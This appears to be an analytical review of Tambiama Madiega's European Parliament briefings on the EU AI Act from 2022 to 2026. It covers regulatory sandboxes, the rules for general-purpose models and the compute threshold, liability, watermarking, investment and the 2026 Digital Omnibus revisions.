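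Madiega and Van De Pol (2022) examined regulatory sandboxes in *Artificial intelligence act and regulatory sandboxes*, published in June 2022. The byline, "Tambiama Madiega with Anne Louise Van De Pol", suggests that Madiega was the main author. According to Marcelin (2026), in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, sandboxes began with British financial technology in 2016, and studies suggest that they reduced legal uncertainty and attracted venture capital. The 2022 paper listed others in transport, energy, telecoms and health, and noted that the UK and Norway already had sandboxes for AI.

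The Commission's draft allowed but did not require EU countries to set up AI sandboxes. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act and regulatory sandboxes* page lists three issues that academics and stakeholders had raised.

One issue was that companies in a sandbox had no special protection from liability, so a start-up whose system injured someone during a test could still have to pay damages. Protection would make companies more willing to take part, but it might leave the injured person without compensation unless someone else paid.

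Critics also wanted a more harmonised approach to sandboxes. If each country ran them differently, a start-up's chances of getting into one and what it could do there would depend on where it was based.

The last issue was data protection, because the draft let companies in a sandbox use personal data to develop AI but also said that the EU's data protection regulation still applied. A company that wanted to test a diagnostic system on records a hospital had collected to treat its patients would still have to work out whether data protection law allowed the new use, even though the sandbox was supposed to make such testing easier.

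Madiega and Van De Pol warned that companies could misuse sandboxes, which they said would need an appropriate legal framework to succeed. The Parliament had supported sandboxes in several resolutions, and in their draft report of April 2022, its committees asked for more transparency about how sandboxes worked. The final law went further than the Commission's draft by requiring every country to have at least one.

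## General-purpose AI and the final AI Act, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, nineteen months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. The draft had no specific rules for models that can write, translate and program, so the Parliament and the Council added some during the negotiations. Madiega explained these rules in two short notes in 2023 and in three new editions of the AI Act briefing. He also wrote about liability, watermarking and investment.

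### The March 2023 note

Madiega's *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (2023) came out about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Madiega divided AI into narrow AI, which does specific tasks such as recognising speech, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do many tasks, think abstractly and adapt to new situations. He classed general-purpose AI as AGI, calling it "a new wave of AGI technologies". Developers train general-purpose models, also called foundation models, on large amounts of unlabelled data, and other companies then build products on them with little extra training.

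This was a loose use of "AGI", which most researchers reserve for a system that can match people at almost any intellectual task, and GPT-4 could not do that. The final law avoids the problem by requiring only that a general-purpose model show "significant generality" and be able to do a wide range of distinct tasks.

The note lists many risks of general-purpose models. They are large and opaque, and may develop abilities their makers did not intend. They can discriminate, use toxic language, expose personal information and state falsehoods convincingly. They can make disinformation campaigns more effective, and people who overestimate them may use them unsafely. Madiega also raised the issues of copyright, jobs and who pays when a model causes damage. He mentioned that AI experts were calling for a pause of at least six months in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

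The draft AI Act classified a system by its intended purpose, which was hard to apply to these models because a language model has no single purpose. For example, a small company might build a tool for screening job applicants on top of a large company's model. The tool is high-risk, so the small company has to show that the training data were suitable, but only the large company knows what the data were. Scientists warned that this was a loophole.

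Madiega reported four academic proposals for regulating general-purpose AI. Helberger and Diakopoulos suggested a separate risk category for it, with monitoring of systemic risks like that in the Digital Services Act. Hacker, Engel and Mauer wanted the AI Act to concentrate on high-risk applications of the models, and the Digital Services Act's rules on illegal content to cover the models too. Küspert, Moës and Dunlop called for lasting rules that took account of open-source models and the chain of companies involved. Engler and Renda proposed a voluntary code of conduct and wanted to discourage developers from giving access to their models for high-risk uses. The final law is closest to Helberger and Diakopoulos's proposal, though it also uses codes.

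In the summary, Madiega wrote that lawmakers "need to strike a delicate balance" between encouraging the use of these technologies and ensuring safeguards are in place. Madiega did not attribute this view to anyone else, so it is formally Madiega's own. It is very mild because it leaves open how strict the safeguards should be, so a company that wanted light rules and a campaigner who wanted strict ones could both agree with it.

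All four proposals Madiega cited would have put some rules on general-purpose AI, and none of the sources wanted to leave it out of the Act. Three months later, in the second edition of the AI Act briefing, Madiega added the opposite worry, that overly strict duties on foundation models could discourage investment in Europe.

### The Parliament's negotiating position

*Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2023) summarised the amendments in June 2023 for members who were about to vote on them. At that point only the two lead committees had approved the text, by 84 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions. The note attributes the amendments to "Parliament", although the full Parliament did not adopt them until 14 June, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions.

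The Parliament wanted all providers of foundation models to assess and reduce their models' risks, meet some environmental requirements and register the models in an EU database. Providers of generative models such as ChatGPT would also have to disclose that AI had made the content, design their models not to produce illegal content, and publish information about the copyrighted works they had trained them on.

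Members also wanted the high-risk list to include systems for influencing voters and the systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend posts. The final list does not include the recommendation systems. Members' proposals would have required anyone using a high-risk system to assess its effect on fundamental rights, but the final law requires this of only some users.

The Council had adopted its position in December 2022. It was more willing than Parliament to let the police use live facial recognition, and it wanted the Commission to work out the requirements for general-purpose AI later.

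### From bill to law

The June 2023 edition of the AI Act briefing is mostly the 2021 text with the two positions added near the end. Its overview dates the Council's position to December 2021, a year too early. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, and Madiega rewrote much of the briefing for the March 2024 edition. The Commission's proposal now took up less than two pages, and a description of the agreed text filled most of the second half. The September 2024 edition repeats most of that description, updated to reflect that the Act was in force.

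The most visible change was to the definition of AI. The final law drops the Commission's list of techniques and follows a revised OECD definition, under which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" and has some autonomy. Madiega noted that the new definition is not intended to cover simpler traditional software. This largely addresses the industry complaint that the draft covered basic sorting algorithms, although the Commission still had to write guidelines on which systems the definition covers.

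The Commission had proposed four bans, and the final law had eight. The Parliament did not get everything it wanted:

| Practice | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Banned, with exceptions | Banned | Banned, with exceptions |
| Emotion recognition | Allowed | Banned in policing, border control, work and education | Banned in work and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
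| Predicting who will commit a crime | Allowed | Banned if based on profiling, location or past crimes | Banned if based only on profiling or personality |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV for a database | Allowed | Banned | Banned |

("Allowed" means only that the draft did not ban a system. Some would still have had to meet other requirements.) The ban on social scoring now also covers private companies, as BEUC had asked.

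The "filter" narrows the high-risk category. The Commission's draft treated any system for a listed use as high-risk, but the final law excludes systems that pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they only do a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, or prepare material for someone else to assess. A program that converts job applications into a standard format could be excluded, unless it also profiles the applicants, because profiling always makes a listed system high-risk.

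Madiega wrote that the filter was included "at the Parliament's request", which slightly overstates the Parliament's role. The Council had proposed a similar test six months before the Parliament's vote, as Madiega recorded in the AI Act file of the Legislative Train Schedule.

The 2024 editions have a more important gap. They repeat the academics' objection that the draft gave individuals no right to complain, but omit that the final law lets people complain to a national authority and lets those affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI ask for an explanation. A member who relied on the briefing could easily think the law had ignored the problem.

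### Duties for general-purpose models

The law has two levels of duties for general-purpose models. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, publish a summary of the training content and give information to companies that build on the model, such as the small company with the recruitment tool. Open-source models are exempt from some of these duties, such as disclosing the technical documentation.

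The heavier duties apply only to models that could pose a "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to do widespread harm, for example to public health or security. Their providers must continuously assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents. The Parliament had wanted risk assessments from every provider of a foundation model, so the final law is much narrower on this point. Providers can show they comply by following a code of practice.

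The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. These are simple calculations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each of which does $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second. Together they do $4 \times 10^{18}$ a second, and they reach the threshold after

$$\frac{10^{25}}{4 \times 10^{18}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 29 \text{ days}$$

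If the company stops after 20 days, it has used about $6.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations and the presumption does not apply. Madiega compared the threshold with the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which was ten times higher. On the same chips, it would take about 289 days to reach. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.)

In both 2024 editions, Madiega mistakenly explained "FLOPs" as floating-point operations per second, which measure a computer's speed. The threshold is a total number of operations. The mistake is common because the same abbreviation is used for both. Reaching $10^{25}$ operations every second would take 25 billion of the chips in the example, so the rule would apply to nobody if the explanation were taken literally.

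Madiega reported that Hacker, who welcomed the Act overall, thought the threshold was too high. The briefing does not give Hacker's reasons. An obvious concern is that a model just below the threshold can still be dangerous, especially as developers learn to get the same abilities with less computation. But companies keep training larger models, so more of them will exceed a fixed threshold over time. In April 2024, Madiega thought only GPT-4 and a few other models were close to it, but many have passed it since.

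The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its training data and number of users, and it can change the threshold itself. This makes the exact number less important than it seems. But the Commission has to find such models first, and developers do not have to report how much computation they used until a model reaches the threshold.

### Liability, watermarking and investment

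*Artificial intelligence liability directive* (Madiega, February 2023) covered a bill to help people claim compensation for harm caused by AI. A claimant normally has to prove the damage, someone's fault, and that the fault caused the damage. That last link is hard to prove when nobody can see how a system reached its decision. Under the bill, if a recruitment company had broken the AI Act's rules on training data, for example, a court could have presumed that the bad data led to an applicant's rejection, provided this was reasonably likely. The company could then have tried to disprove the link. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems.

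The consumer group BEUC objected that the bill would still require consumers to prove fault, which it thought practically impossible with such complex systems. The App Association, an industry group, expected more claims and higher insurance costs, and opposed making developers disclose confidential information. Madiega did not side with either group. The Commission later withdrew the proposal, as Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems* noted in 2025.

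Madiega (2023) also wrote the December briefing on watermarking. *How do you know if content is AI created*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that this technique hides a signal in AI-generated content that computers can detect but people cannot see. The AI Act requires providers to make synthetic content detectable, which will probably mean using watermarks. According to the summary on the European Parliament's *Generative AI and watermarking* page, current techniques have "strong technical limitations" in accuracy and robustness. Companies therefore cannot rely on them to comply with the Act. China had already moved to ban AI-generated images without watermarks, and the G7 had asked companies to develop the technique.

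In *AI investment* (2024), written with Rafał Ilnicki, Madiega returned to Europe's weakness in AI, described earlier in the 2020 paper on digital sovereignty. In 2022, private investment in AI was €44 billion in the United States, €12 billion in China and €10.2 billion in the EU and the United Kingdom together. American companies were developing 73% of large language models and Chinese companies 15%. The EU planned to spend €2.1 billion on AI over seven years through its Digital Europe programme. The note does not address whether regulation was part of the cause of Europe's weakness, which was the main point of the earlier dispute over the Act's cost.

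### New bylines and the Digital Omnibus

Madiega's present post is unclear. The version of the AI Act tracker file that lists Madiega as author is dated 15 December 2024, but its text stops in October 2023, during the negotiations, so it is poor evidence of what Madiega was doing at the end of 2024. By May 2026 the file listed Maria Niestadt as its author instead.

This does not mean that Madiega had left, since a tracker file probably names whoever currently maintains it. De Luca is the named author of *AI liability directive*, the tracker file on that bill, although Madiega wrote the briefing on it. Niestadt's version of the AI Act file also keeps some of Madiega's sentences, including an awkward one about prohibiting "a wider range of AI practices as originally proposed".

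Niestadt also wrote *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the briefing on the first major revision of the Act. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025 because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late and some countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the law. According to Niestadt, negotiators agreed on a text on 7 May 2026, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June. The Council approved it later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

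Madiega's 2024 editions are now wrong about some of the dates. They say that the rules for high-risk systems apply 24 months after the Act's entry into force (August 2026), or 36 months (August 2027) for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The new dates are December 2027 and August 2028, so the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), which Marcelin updated in October 2026, says that the Act will take full effect in 2028.

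The list of eight bans is out of date too. The Omnibus added a ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn photographs into fake nudes, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). It also restricted AI-generated child sexual abuse material and simplified compliance for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. It kept the risk levels and the main duties.

Critics disagreed about whether the changes went too far or not far enough. BEUC objected to the delay and to several proposed cuts in companies' duties. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thought the Act overregulated high-risk systems and called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Business groups complained that the Act overlapped with laws on particular products, an overlap Hacker had already criticised in Madiega's March 2024 edition.

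The Omnibus is also relevant to the 2021 argument about cost. Niestadt reported that the Commission had originally estimated a company's maximum costs at €10,000, and now accepted that several of its estimates might have been too low. This supports the general complaint that the Commission had underestimated the burden, but not the €31 billion figure, which was too high for a different reason.

### Use outside the Parliament

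Several legal websites have republished the briefings. The American Inns of Court, an association that trains lawyers and judges, hosts the June 2023 edition of the AI Act briefing as "exhibit 9", probably for a training session. The Italian newsletter LeggeZero hosts the March 2024 edition, and the banking-law site Diritto Bancario hosts the September edition. ComplexDiscovery, a site for people who handle electronic evidence, hosts the note on the Parliament's negotiating position.

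This evidence shows that practitioners wanted a short, free explanation of the law, but not that they adopted any of Madiega's arguments. Colleagues at EPRS also still use the papers. Marcelin's 2026 timeline links to the June 2023 note for the changes the Parliament and the Council made to the bill.
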